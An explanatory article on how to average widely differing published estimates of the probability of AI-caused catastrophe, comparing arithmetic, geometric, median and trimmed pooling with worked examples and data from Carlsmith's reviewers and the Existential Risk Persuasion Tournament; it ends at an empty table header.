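# Averaging AI catastrophe estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

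## The estimates, what they measure and how far apart they are

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company executives and critics of the industry have published personal estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), a term that appeared on rationalist internet forums around 2009 and reached the press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Published values run from below one in a million to above 99%. A regulator or a funder of safety research who wants to act on these estimates may try to pool them, or combine them into a single probability. With numbers this far apart, different ways of averaging can give results that differ by a factor of ten.

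### Estimates from one in five million to 99.99%

In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad gave one of the lowest explicit estimates, putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He was reviewing a draft report by Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith published the figure with those of the other reviewers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. One reader of the post said they had guffawed at Thorstad's figure. Another replied that there is nothing wrong in principle with very low probabilities, but agreed that some of the reviewers' numbers looked ridiculous.

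Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the head of AMI Labs, is at least as unworried but gives no number. Forlini (2026) reports that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In earlier remarks he called it less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out. Compilers of p(doom) lists have had to turn that comparison into a figure, and one popular list puts him below 0.01%. But Aird's (2020) database of existential-risk estimates includes the philosopher Toby Ord's figure for asteroids and comets, which is about one in a million by 2120. Combined with Ord's figure, LeCun's remark implies a ceiling a hundred times lower than the one on the list.

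Many of the best-known recent figures lie between 10% and 50%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He was giving his personal view, not the company's, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and he added that the risk from current models remains low. That week the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", without giving a date. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, the blogger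 Michael Dickens (2025) gave a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but described his numbers as poorly thought out.

The highest estimates come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him, according to a 2025 profile that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. The remark is older than the profile, which does not date it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, with no time horizon.

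None of these people derived their number from past cases, because there are none. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Hinton largely agrees, and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". The figures are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. The objection is a good reason to distrust their precision but a weaker reason to ignore them, because a person who declines to give a number still has to decide how much precaution to take.

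### Which catastrophe

People use "doom" for at least four different events. Hubinger means extinction, with no survivors. Dickens means an existential catastrophe, which he defines as an event that kills all humans or permanently curtails civilization's potential. His definition includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about extinction and about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

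Others have in mind the loss of most of the value that the future could have held, and here the number may not be a probability at all. Aird's database includes a figure of about 10% from 2019 by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. It stands for the amount by which failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. A 10% chance of losing everything would produce that figure, and so would a 20% chance of losing half. (Christiano said at the time that he had made the number up.)

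One person's estimate can change a lot depending on the event in question. In 2023 Christiano gave roughly 20% for an AI takeover, and roughly 50% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Those answers are consistent, because there are ways to ruin the future without a takeover. Extinction can't be more probable than existential catastrophe, because it is one kind of existential catastrophe. But disempowerment could be more or less probable than the death of a tenth of humanity, because either could happen without the other. AI systems could take control without killing many people, and a pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge.

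Forecasts of different events can easily seem to contradict each other, as in Dickens's complaint about Metaculus, a forecasting website. He found 0.3% there for human extinction before 2100 from any cause, and an implied 12% for a fall of more than 95% in the world's population. A commenter replied with newer values, 0.5% and 3.5%, and pointed out that they fit together if a collapse on that scale has a 14% chance of ending in extinction. A reader may find 14% too low or too high, but the two forecasts are logically consistent.

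### By when, and on what condition

Some retellings shorten an estimate's time horizon. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives "this decade", although the article itself gives the longer period, and Shendruk presents Hubinger's post as a claim about 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was answering the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus's denial covers a shorter period than Hubinger's estimate, so both could be right if the danger lies mostly in the 2030s.

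Converting estimates to a common date requires a view about timing that the original estimates do not contain. Aird converts estimates of existential risk from all causes combined by working out a constant yearly rate and extending it over a century. The same method turns Hubinger's 10% per decade into about 54% by 2100. But a constant rate suits asteroids better than AI, because most people who worry about AI expect the danger to arrive with a particular technology. Someone who expects the outcome to be decided in the 2030s might give nearly the same figure for 2040 as for 2100.

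Some estimates also depend on a condition. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that everyone dies *if* someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Neither statement gives the probability that anyone will build such a system. If AI can cause the catastrophe only once advanced AI exists, the link between the two kinds of estimate is

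P(catastrophe by a date) = P(advanced AI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given advanced AI).

Which of two forecasters is more pessimistic can depend on whether their estimates assume that the relevant AI systems are feasible. Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, an estimate he called highly unstable. He put 65% on the systems being feasible by then, which makes the risk about 8% if they are. The philosopher David Wallace, one of his reviewers, put the overall risk at 2%, but he gave the systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. His estimate of the risk if they are feasible is therefore about 20%, more than twice Carlsmith's.

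For these reasons, nobody can pool the numbers in the previous pages as they stand. The mean of Hubinger's 10%, Amodei's 25% and Yudkowsky's 99.5% is about 45%, but that is not the probability of any one event. Aird warned in 2020 that most entries within each category of his database were not estimates of exactly the same thing. A chart on Simon Fraser University's website, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, includes a similar caution about conditions, time horizons and definitions.

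In June 2024 Hinton explained that his own impression was that the risk was above 50%, and that he arrived at 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions. The lower figure is an all-things-considered estimate, which already allows for the chance that his own model is wrong. Averaging it with the estimates of the colleagues he listened to counts their opinions twice. Aird also thought his entries were unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers or talked at length.

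Estimates differ widely even when everyone uses the same definition. Carlsmith's twelve reviewers had all read the same report, and the survey they filled in asked for the probability of one event by one date. Their overall answers for 2070 were 0.00002%, below 0.001%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30%, 65% and above 77%. Six of the twelve lie between 0.4% and 9%, but the highest is nearly four million times the lowest. Larger groups also disagree. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers that Hanania cites in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

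### Probability, odds and log odds

Comparing numbers like these requires a second scale, log odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.9, for example, gives odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, here to base ten, so a difference of one in log odds is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, in the odds.

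| Probability | Odds, p/(1 − p) | Odds in words | Log odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00010001 | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |

Odds and probability are almost equal when the probability is small, and they diverge as it grows. The log odds scale has no upper or lower limit, and it spreads out the probabilities near 0 and 1 that are close together on the probability scale. In log odds, 0.0001 is as far from 0.01 as 0.5 is from 0.99. Thorstad's figure is −6.7 on this scale. Yampolskiy has given both 99.9% and 99.999999% at different times. These differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point as probabilities, but their log odds are 3 and 8, so the odds are five orders of magnitude apart. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2024 estimate of 0% cannot be placed on the scale,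 because zero has no logarithm.

Odds are the natural scale for learning from evidence. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, divided by how probable it would be if it were not. The writer Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, reported that his estimate had risen from 3.38% in about a year. In odds that is a move from 0.035 to 0.211, so if he followed Bayes' rule, the year's news must have been about six times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The same news would take someone at 50% to 86%, and someone at one in a million to about six in a million. In log odds all three people move by the same distance, 0.78.

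Expected value is calculated from probabilities instead, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. With eight billion people alive, a 20% chance of extinction means 1.6 billion expected deaths, and a 0.02% chance means 1.6 million. Each percentage point adds 80 million, whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%. In log odds, the step from 1% to 2% is more than seventeen times as large as the step from 50% to 51%.

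So an average that looks sensible to someone weighing expected deaths may look odd to someone weighing evidence. Carlsmith's reviewers all gave estimates for the same event and the same date, which makes them a fair test of what single number, if any, such estimates jointly support.

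## How the averages are computed, and why they can differ tenfold

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a group smaller than Carlsmith's twelve reviewers. Suppose five people estimate the probability of the same AI catastrophe by the same date, and answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 20% and 90%. One common way of averaging these answers gives 22.2%, and another gives 1.8%.

### Five ways to pool

The arithmetic pool is the ordinary average. For n people with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

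arithmetic pool = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The five estimates add up to 1.1111, so the arithmetic pool is 22.2%. Statisticians call this rule the linear pool, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the literature on it back to at least 1961. Nearly all of the 22.2% comes from two people, with 18 percentage points from the person at 0.9 and 4 from the person at 0.2. The other three together add about a fifth of a point.

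The median is the middle estimate, here 1%. A group with an even number of people has two middle estimates, and the usual convention is to take the point halfway between them. A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and the k highest estimates and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the n − 2k middle estimates) / (n − 2k).

Dropping the lowest and highest estimates leaves 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, which average 7.0%. *Forecast combinations* lists a "trimmed opinion pool" of this general kind among the alternatives to the plain average. Trimming cuts the result by two thirds because the 0.9 was adding most of the plain average and the 0.0001 was adding almost nothing.

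The other two rules multiply the estimates instead of adding them. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and the simplest version applies it directly to the probabilities:

geometric mean of probabilities = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

The geometric mean of the five estimates is 1.1%. This is not a coherent probability, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and their geometric means generally don't. For example, if one forecaster gives an event a 99% chance and another gives it 1%, the geometric mean is √(0.99 × 0.01), or 9.9%. Their probabilities that the event will *not* happen are 1% and 99%, which also have a geometric mean of 9.9%, so the two results add up to only about 20%. In the five-person example, the geometric means are 1.1% for catastrophe and 60.2% for no catastrophe, which together fall 38.7 percentage points short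 of 100%.

The remedy is to rescale. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, divide each geometric mean by the sum of the geometric means for all the possible outcomes, so that the results add up to 100%. In the example that means dividing 1.1% by 61.3%, which gives 1.8%. This is the geometric pool, which many statisticians call the logarithmic pool. The same number comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting it back to a probability:

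pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where each o = p/(1 − p);

geometric pool = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds).

Pooling the odds by their geometric mean gives the same result as taking the geometric means of the probabilities for and against catastrophe, then rescaling them to sum to one. Rescaling divides both means by the same number, so it doesn't change their ratio, which is the pooled odds. This equivalence is easy to miss, and the forum post *Aggregating forecasts* discussed the geometric mean of odds and the geometric mean of probabilities as different methods until a reader pointed out that they coincide after rescaling.

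Since multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, the geometric pool is also the ordinary average carried out in log odds:

| Estimate | Odds | Log odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00010001 | −4.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.001001 | −3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | −2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.95 |
| **Average of the log odds** | | **−1.73** |

Log odds of −1.73 correspond to odds of 0.0187 and a probability of 1.8%. The two forecasters at 99% and 1% have odds of 99 and 1/99. The product of these odds is 1, so the pooled probability is 50%, both for the event and for its opposite.

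Someone who trusts some forecasters more than others can give them weights that add up to one. The arithmetic pool then becomes a weighted average of the probabilities, and the geometric pool a weighted average of the log odds. Extremizing multiplies the average log odds by a factor γ greater than one, which pushes the pool away from 50%. People do this when they suspect that each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes how γ connects the geometric pool to a more aggressive rule. With two forecasters, γ = 1 gives the geometric pool, and γ = 2 multiplies their odds together without taking a root. For the five estimates, a γ of 1.5 lowers the geometric pool from 1.8% to 0.25%.

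### How far one person can move the pool

Suppose the most sceptical of the five goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Or suppose that the sceptic stays put and the most worried person goes from 90% to 99%. The rules respond very differently:

| Rule | Original five | Lowest falls to 0.000001 | Highest rises to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 22.2% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
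| Geometric pool | 1.8% | 0.74% | 2.9% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.12% | 0.45% | 1.15% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The sceptic's change of mind lowers the arithmetic pool by two thousandths of a percentage point. Even an estimate of zero, the lowest possible, would not lower it much more. If one person out of n gives an estimate of q, the arithmetic pool is at least q/n, whatever the others estimate. In the example, the person at 90% alone keeps the pool at 18% or higher. In a group of a hundred, one person at 90% keeps it at 0.9% or higher, even if the other ninety-nine estimate zero.

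The geometric pool has no such floor. If one person's odds change by a factor of k, the pooled odds change by the nth root of k. The sceptic's odds fell by a factor of 100, and the fifth root of 100 is about 2.5, so the pooled odds fell by a factor of 2.5. The worried person's move from 90% to 99% multiplied their odds by 11, and the fifth root of 11 is 1.6. (The unscaled geometric mean of probabilities barely notices the second change, which is another reason to avoid it. It responds to extreme confidence that the event won't happen but hardly at all to extreme confidence that it will.)

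The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that an unreliable source can shift an average of log odds arbitrarily far, but can shift an average of probabilities only by a limited amount. This is correct, but in a large group the nth root greatly reduces each person's influence. Among a hundred people, one person who cuts their odds a hundredfold lowers the pooled odds by less than 5%. To lower the pooled odds tenfold, that person would have to divide their own by 10 to the power of 100. An answer of exactly zero makes the pooled odds zero, unless someone else has answered 100%, in which case the pooled odds are undefined.

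The limit on the arithmetic pool applies only to percentage points, not to ratios. A commenter on the post imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic pool is 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. The tenth person raises the pool by just under one percentage point, a tenth of the gap between them and the others, which is within the limit. But that multiplies the pool by a million. The geometric pool rises only fivefold, to about 1 in 20 million.

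Another commenter replied with a case in which the ten numbers are the same but the outlier should be trusted over the other nine. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within the next twelve months. Nine work out from the sequence's length how unlikely a match is and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19 and says 1 in 10. A formula that uses only the ten numbers gives the same average for the virus as for the lottery.

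### Why a modest spread gives a tenfold gap

When no estimate is extreme, the choice of rule hardly matters. Tammet and colleagues pool 30% and 80% and get 55% from the arithmetic rule and 57% from the geometric one. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) begins with a meteorologist advising the governor of Florida about a hurricane. Three weather models put the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic pool is 35% and the geometric pool is 31%, a difference that seems unlikely to change a decision about evacuation.

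The arithmetic and geometric pools differ widely when one of the estimates is close to zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the geometric pool of 0.001 and 0.5 as about 3%. The arithmetic pool of the same two estimates is 25%, about eight times as high.

When probabilities are small, they are nearly equal to the corresponding odds, so the geometric pool is close to the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose two people give estimates of 2% and 0.005%, which are a factor of 20 above and below 0.1%. The geometric pool is about 0.1%. The arithmetic pool is about 1%, ten times the geometric pool, because half of 2% is 1% and the lower estimate adds almost nothing.

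Larger groups need an assumption about how the estimates spread out. A convenient one is that they are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the logarithms have mean m and standard deviation s, in natural-log units, the geometric mean is exp(m) and the arithmetic mean is exp(m + s²/2). So

arithmetic pool / geometric pool ≈ exp(s²/2).

This ratio equals ten when s²/2 equals the natural logarithm of 10, which makes s about 2.15. One order of magnitude is 2.303 natural-log units, so a standard deviation of about 0.93 orders of magnitude produces a tenfold ratio.

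| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Arithmetic pool ÷ geometric pool |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.93 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 1.32 | 100 |

The ratio rises steeply because the formula squares the spread before taking the exponential. Doubling the spread therefore raises the ratio to the fourth power, from 1.94 to about 14.

A spread of 0.93 orders of magnitude is not unusual for this subject. If the median is 1 in 10,000, about two thirds of the estimates lie between 1 in 85,000 and 1 in 1,200. The geometric pool then equals the median, and the arithmetic pool is 1 in 1,000.

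Half of that arithmetic pool comes from the 1.6% of people whose estimates are above 1%. A random panel of fifty people from such a population has about a 45% chance of including none of them, so its arithmetic pool depends heavily on whether one or two of them take part. The geometric pool is much steadier. About two times in three, a panel of fifty would have a geometric pool within a factor of 1.4 of the population's.

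The formula breaks down when some of the probabilities are large. In the running example, the five estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.75 orders of magnitude in their odds, so the formula gives a ratio of more than 3,000. Multiplying 1.8% by 3,000 gives a probability far above 100%. The real ratio is only 12, because neither the estimates nor their arithmetic pool can exceed 100%. The lognormal formula is useful when everyone in a group thinks the risk is small but they disagree about how small, but it badly exaggerates the gap when the group includes someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks the risk is large.

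### Two camps

Using a bell curve also assumes that most people are near the middle. Suppose instead that half of a group puts the risk at 0.01% and the other half at 90%. The arithmetic pool is 45%. The geometric pool is 2.9%, because the geometric mean of the odds is √(0.0001 × 9), or about 0.03.

The pooled odds of 0.03, a probability of 2.9%, are 300 times the sceptical camp's odds, and the worried camp's odds are 300 times the pooled odds. A newspaper that reported either 2.9% or 45% as the experts' view would be describing a moderate position that no expert in the group holds. Anyone who publishes a pool of such estimates should also publish their distribution.

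The median and the trimmed mean don't help much here. With the camps exactly equal in size, trimming the same number of people from each end leaves the average at 45%. The two middle estimates are 0.01% and 90%, and the point halfway between them is 45% on the probability scale but 2.9% in log odds, so taking the median still requires choosing a scale. One extra person would move the median to 0.01% if they joined the sceptical camp, or to 90% if they joined the worried camp.

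The pools move more smoothly as people change camps, though at different rates. If a tenth of the group moves from the sceptical camp to the worried one, the arithmetic pool rises from 45% to 54%, and the geometric pool roughly triples, from 2.9% to 8.6%. If a tenth moves the other way, the arithmetic pool falls to 36% and the geometric pool to just under 1%. Whoever recruits a survey's respondents therefore has a lot of influence over the result under either rule.

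### When the geometric pool is higher

So far the geometric pool has nearly always been the lower of the two, but it can also be the higher, because it treats confidence in doom the same way as confidence in safety. Suppose three people say 0.1 and a fourth says 0.999. The arithmetic pool is 32%, and the geometric pool is 52%. In log odds, each of the three is at −0.95 and the fourth is at 3.00, so the fourth person slightly outweighs the other three combined.

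In this example, the geometric pool is the less extreme of the two, since its 52% is much closer to an even chance than 32% is. The common description of it as always the more extreme is therefore wrong.

The geometric pool can't be higher than the arithmetic pool if every estimate is at or below 50%, and it can't be lower if every estimate is at or above 50%. This is because the S-shaped curve that converts log odds into probabilities bends upward below 50%, so averaging the log odds and then converting gives a lower result than averaging the probabilities. Above 50% the curve bends downward and the effect is reversed. When a group has estimates on both sides of 50%, either pool can be higher. Most published estimates of AI risk are below 50%, so the geometric pool will usually be lower, though a few people at 99.9% or more could reverse that in a small group.

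### Splitting the catastrophe into parts

Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that the geometric pool is defined only relative to a partition, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Changing the list can change the pooled probability, which matters here because doom has so many definitions.

Two people might both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 11%, with one assigning 10% to extinction and 1% to permanent disempowerment, and the other the reverse. If they estimate only the probability of a catastrophe in a survey, the geometric pool of their answers is 11%. If they instead divide 100% among extinction, disempowerment and neither, the geometric means are 3.2%, 3.2% and 89%, which add up to 95.3%. After rescaling, extinction and disempowerment get 3.3% each, so the pooled probability of a catastrophe is 6.6%, even though both people still put it at 11%.

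The arithmetic pool is 11% in both versions of the survey, with 5.5% for each kind of catastrophe in the second. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on the theory of forecasting, calls the arithmetic rule eventwise-independent, meaning that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities people gave that outcome. The thesis adds that this is not always desirable, because how people divide probability among the other outcomes can be informative.

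Geometric pooling can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when each outcome is asked about separately. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Applied to one event at a time, the geometric rule gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. A commenter suggested rescaling them to a third each. The reply was that the pooled probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the second and third. Anyone planning to report a geometric pool from a survey therefore has to settle the list of outcomes in advance, and two surveys with different lists can get different pools from people with identical beliefs.

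## What the published surveys give under each averaging rule

Carlsmith's twelve reviewers all estimated the probability of the same event by the same date. The arithmetic pool of their estimates is 16.8%, more than ten times the geometric pool of 1.3%, if "below 0.001%" counts as 0.001% and "above 77%" as 77%. The median is 2.75%.

| Reviewers included | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
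| All twelve | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Without the two lowest | 20.1% | 7.4% |
| Without the two highest | 5.9% | 0.45% |

The two highest estimates account for nearly 12 of the arithmetic pool's 16.8 percentage points. The two lowest barely change that figure, but they cut the geometric pool to about a sixth of what it would be without them. Several larger groups have answered similar questions since 2022, though most of the published results are medians or means.

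### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on questions that resolve within about two years. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. (Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. She seems to have the numbers the wrong way round, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.)

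Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for accuracy, but its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds.

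Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be checked in time to reward forecasters for accuracy. For questions beyond 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the answers of other superforecasters and experts and are scored on those predictions. This gives participants a reason to take the questions seriously, but it rewards people for knowing others' opinions, and those people may or may not be better at predicting the future.

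The AI extinction question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by a given year. For 2100, the median was 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians for 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts.

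Hadshar's post reports medians throughout. A median suits data like these because one high forecast usually has little effect on it. In a group of 88, one person at 50% contributes 0.57 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the superforecasters' median. With a median, the analyst also doesn't have to decide what to do with a forecast of exactly zero. But a median doesn't show how many people are far above it or how far above it they are.

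A median can also look more certain than it is. One commenter on the announcement found the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median risk of extinction from all causes surprisingly narrow, with an upper end only about twice the lower. Another replied that the interval describes uncertainty about what the median superforecaster would say. The interval can therefore be narrow even when individual forecasts differ by a factor of a million.

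The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1% assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Under the same assumption, the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Anyone who now expects AGI much sooner than the participants did in 2022 has reason to think the same people would give higher numbers today.

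According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the Institute asked in late spring 2026 about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Answers to that question are best compared with the XPT's 2.13% and 12%, which also aren't estimates of extinction risk.

### Counting people or counting groups

The simplest way to get one number from the XPT is to pool the superforecasters' median with the AI experts' median. This requires choosing an averaging rule and weights. The two groups can have equal weight, or each person can, which gives the superforecasters three quarters of the total weight because there were three times as many of them.

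| AI extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Equal groups, arithmetic | Equal groups, geometric | By headcount, arithmetic | By headcount, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.010% | 0.0014% | 0.0050% | 0.00037% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.57% | 0.18% | 0.30% | 0.073% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.64% |

For 2100, the choice of weights and the choice of averaging rule each change the answer by a factor of about 1.6. The rule matters much more for 2030, because the two medians differ by a factor of 200 rather than eight. The arithmetic pool for 2030 is seven times the geometric one with equal group weights, and more than thirteen times with headcount weights.

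Headcounts are partly an accident of recruitment, which weakens the case for weighting by them. That case is that each participant did their own thinking, so 88 opinions contain more information than 29. The same discussion of the announcement gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, and one commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another, quoting the Institute's report, wrote that about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of superforecasters. Members of the effective altruism movement have long worried about AI. If the Institute had recruited sixty more AI experts, the headcount-weighted estimate would have risen without anyone learning anything new about AI.

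Equal group weights avoid this, but they give each AI expert three times the influence of each superforecaster. They also depend on how the analyst draws the groups. For instance, adding experts in other fields as a third group would reduce the AI experts' share from a half to a third.

A record of accuracy might settle how much weight each group's estimates should get, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect one. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on which the superforecasters and the domain experts did about equally well overall. This removes one argument for favouring the superforecasters, that they are better at forecasting. It is only weak evidence about which group is right about 2100, since people can be equally good at predicting the next three years and still disagree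 widely about the rest of the century.

Selecting participants by reciprocal score, by contrast, lowers the estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%. With equal weights, the arithmetic average of these medians is 0.16% and the geometric average is 0.15%, so this selection lowers the arithmetic result tenfold and makes the two rules nearly agree. However, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, which might only mean that they are a small social group whose members have talked a lot about forecasting.

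### Pooling the individual forecasts

All of these pools leave out most of the disagreement because they average a single number from each group. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, used the individual forecasts instead. He had 163 forecasts for AI extinction, 46 more than the superforecasters and AI experts together supplied, so the rest presumably came from experts in other fields.

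Grilo converted each person's probability for the period from 2023 to 2100 into a constant yearly risk. If p is the probability for all 78 years,

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78).

He then averaged the yearly risks. Converting his results back gives approximate figures for the whole period:

| AI extinction, forecasts above zero | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000012% | about 1 in a million |
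| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.0055% | about 0.4% |
| Geometric pool | 0.0055% | a little over 0.4% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.120% | between 3.5% and 9% |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% |
| Highest forecast | 3.19% | 92% |

The arithmetic pool by 2100 is a range because the same average yearly risk can produce different average total risks. The pool is at most 8.9%, which is the total if every participant has a yearly risk of 0.120%. It would be lowest, at about 3.5%, if just under 4% of participants shared the highest forecast, 92%, and the rest were near zero, since their yearly risks would also average 0.120%.

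The arithmetic pool of the individual forecasts is between 8 and 20 times their geometric pool, compared with a ratio of only 1.6 when the two group medians are pooled. Using individual forecasts instead of medians raises the arithmetic result from at most 1.7% to at least 3.5%, and lowers the geometric result from at least 0.64% to less than 0.5%. Taking medians first discards the forecasts of 37% or 92%, which dominate an arithmetic pool, and those of one in a million, which pull down a geometric one. The published XPT medians therefore understate how much the choice of rule matters.

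Part of the change comes from the extra participants, since Grilo's sample includes people who were neither superforecasters nor AI experts. His table doesn't separate the groups, so it can't show how much the averaging rules differ among superforecasters alone or AI experts alone. The medians in Hadshar's post can't show this either. Finding that out would require calculating the averages for each group from the individual forecasts.

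Seven of the 163 forecasts were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo excluded these, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive, though he supposed the forecasters meant "astronomically low". Including the zeros would lower the arithmetic pool by only about 4%, but it would make the geometric pool zero. Replacing them with one in a million gives a geometric pool of about 0.3%, and replacing them with the lowest nonzero forecast, about 1 in 100 billion, gives just under 0.2%. Excluding them removes seven of the most sceptical forecasters, so the figure of a little over 0.4% is, if anything, too high as a geometric pool of everybody's views.

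Grilo thought that a person's degree of optimism or pessimism mattered much more than the averaging method. For AI extinction, the 95th percentile of the yearly risks is 489,000 times the 5th percentile, while the highest of his averages is only about 22 times the lowest. But a funder who has decided to rely on the whole group, rather than on one person's view, still has to choose an average, and a factor of about twenty in the estimated risk could easily decide whether a project is worth the money.

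The rules disagree less about some comparisons between risks. Grilo made the same calculations for nuclear war and for non-anthropogenic causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, leaving out natural diseases. His yearly figures give these ratios:

| | Arithmetic pool | Median | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
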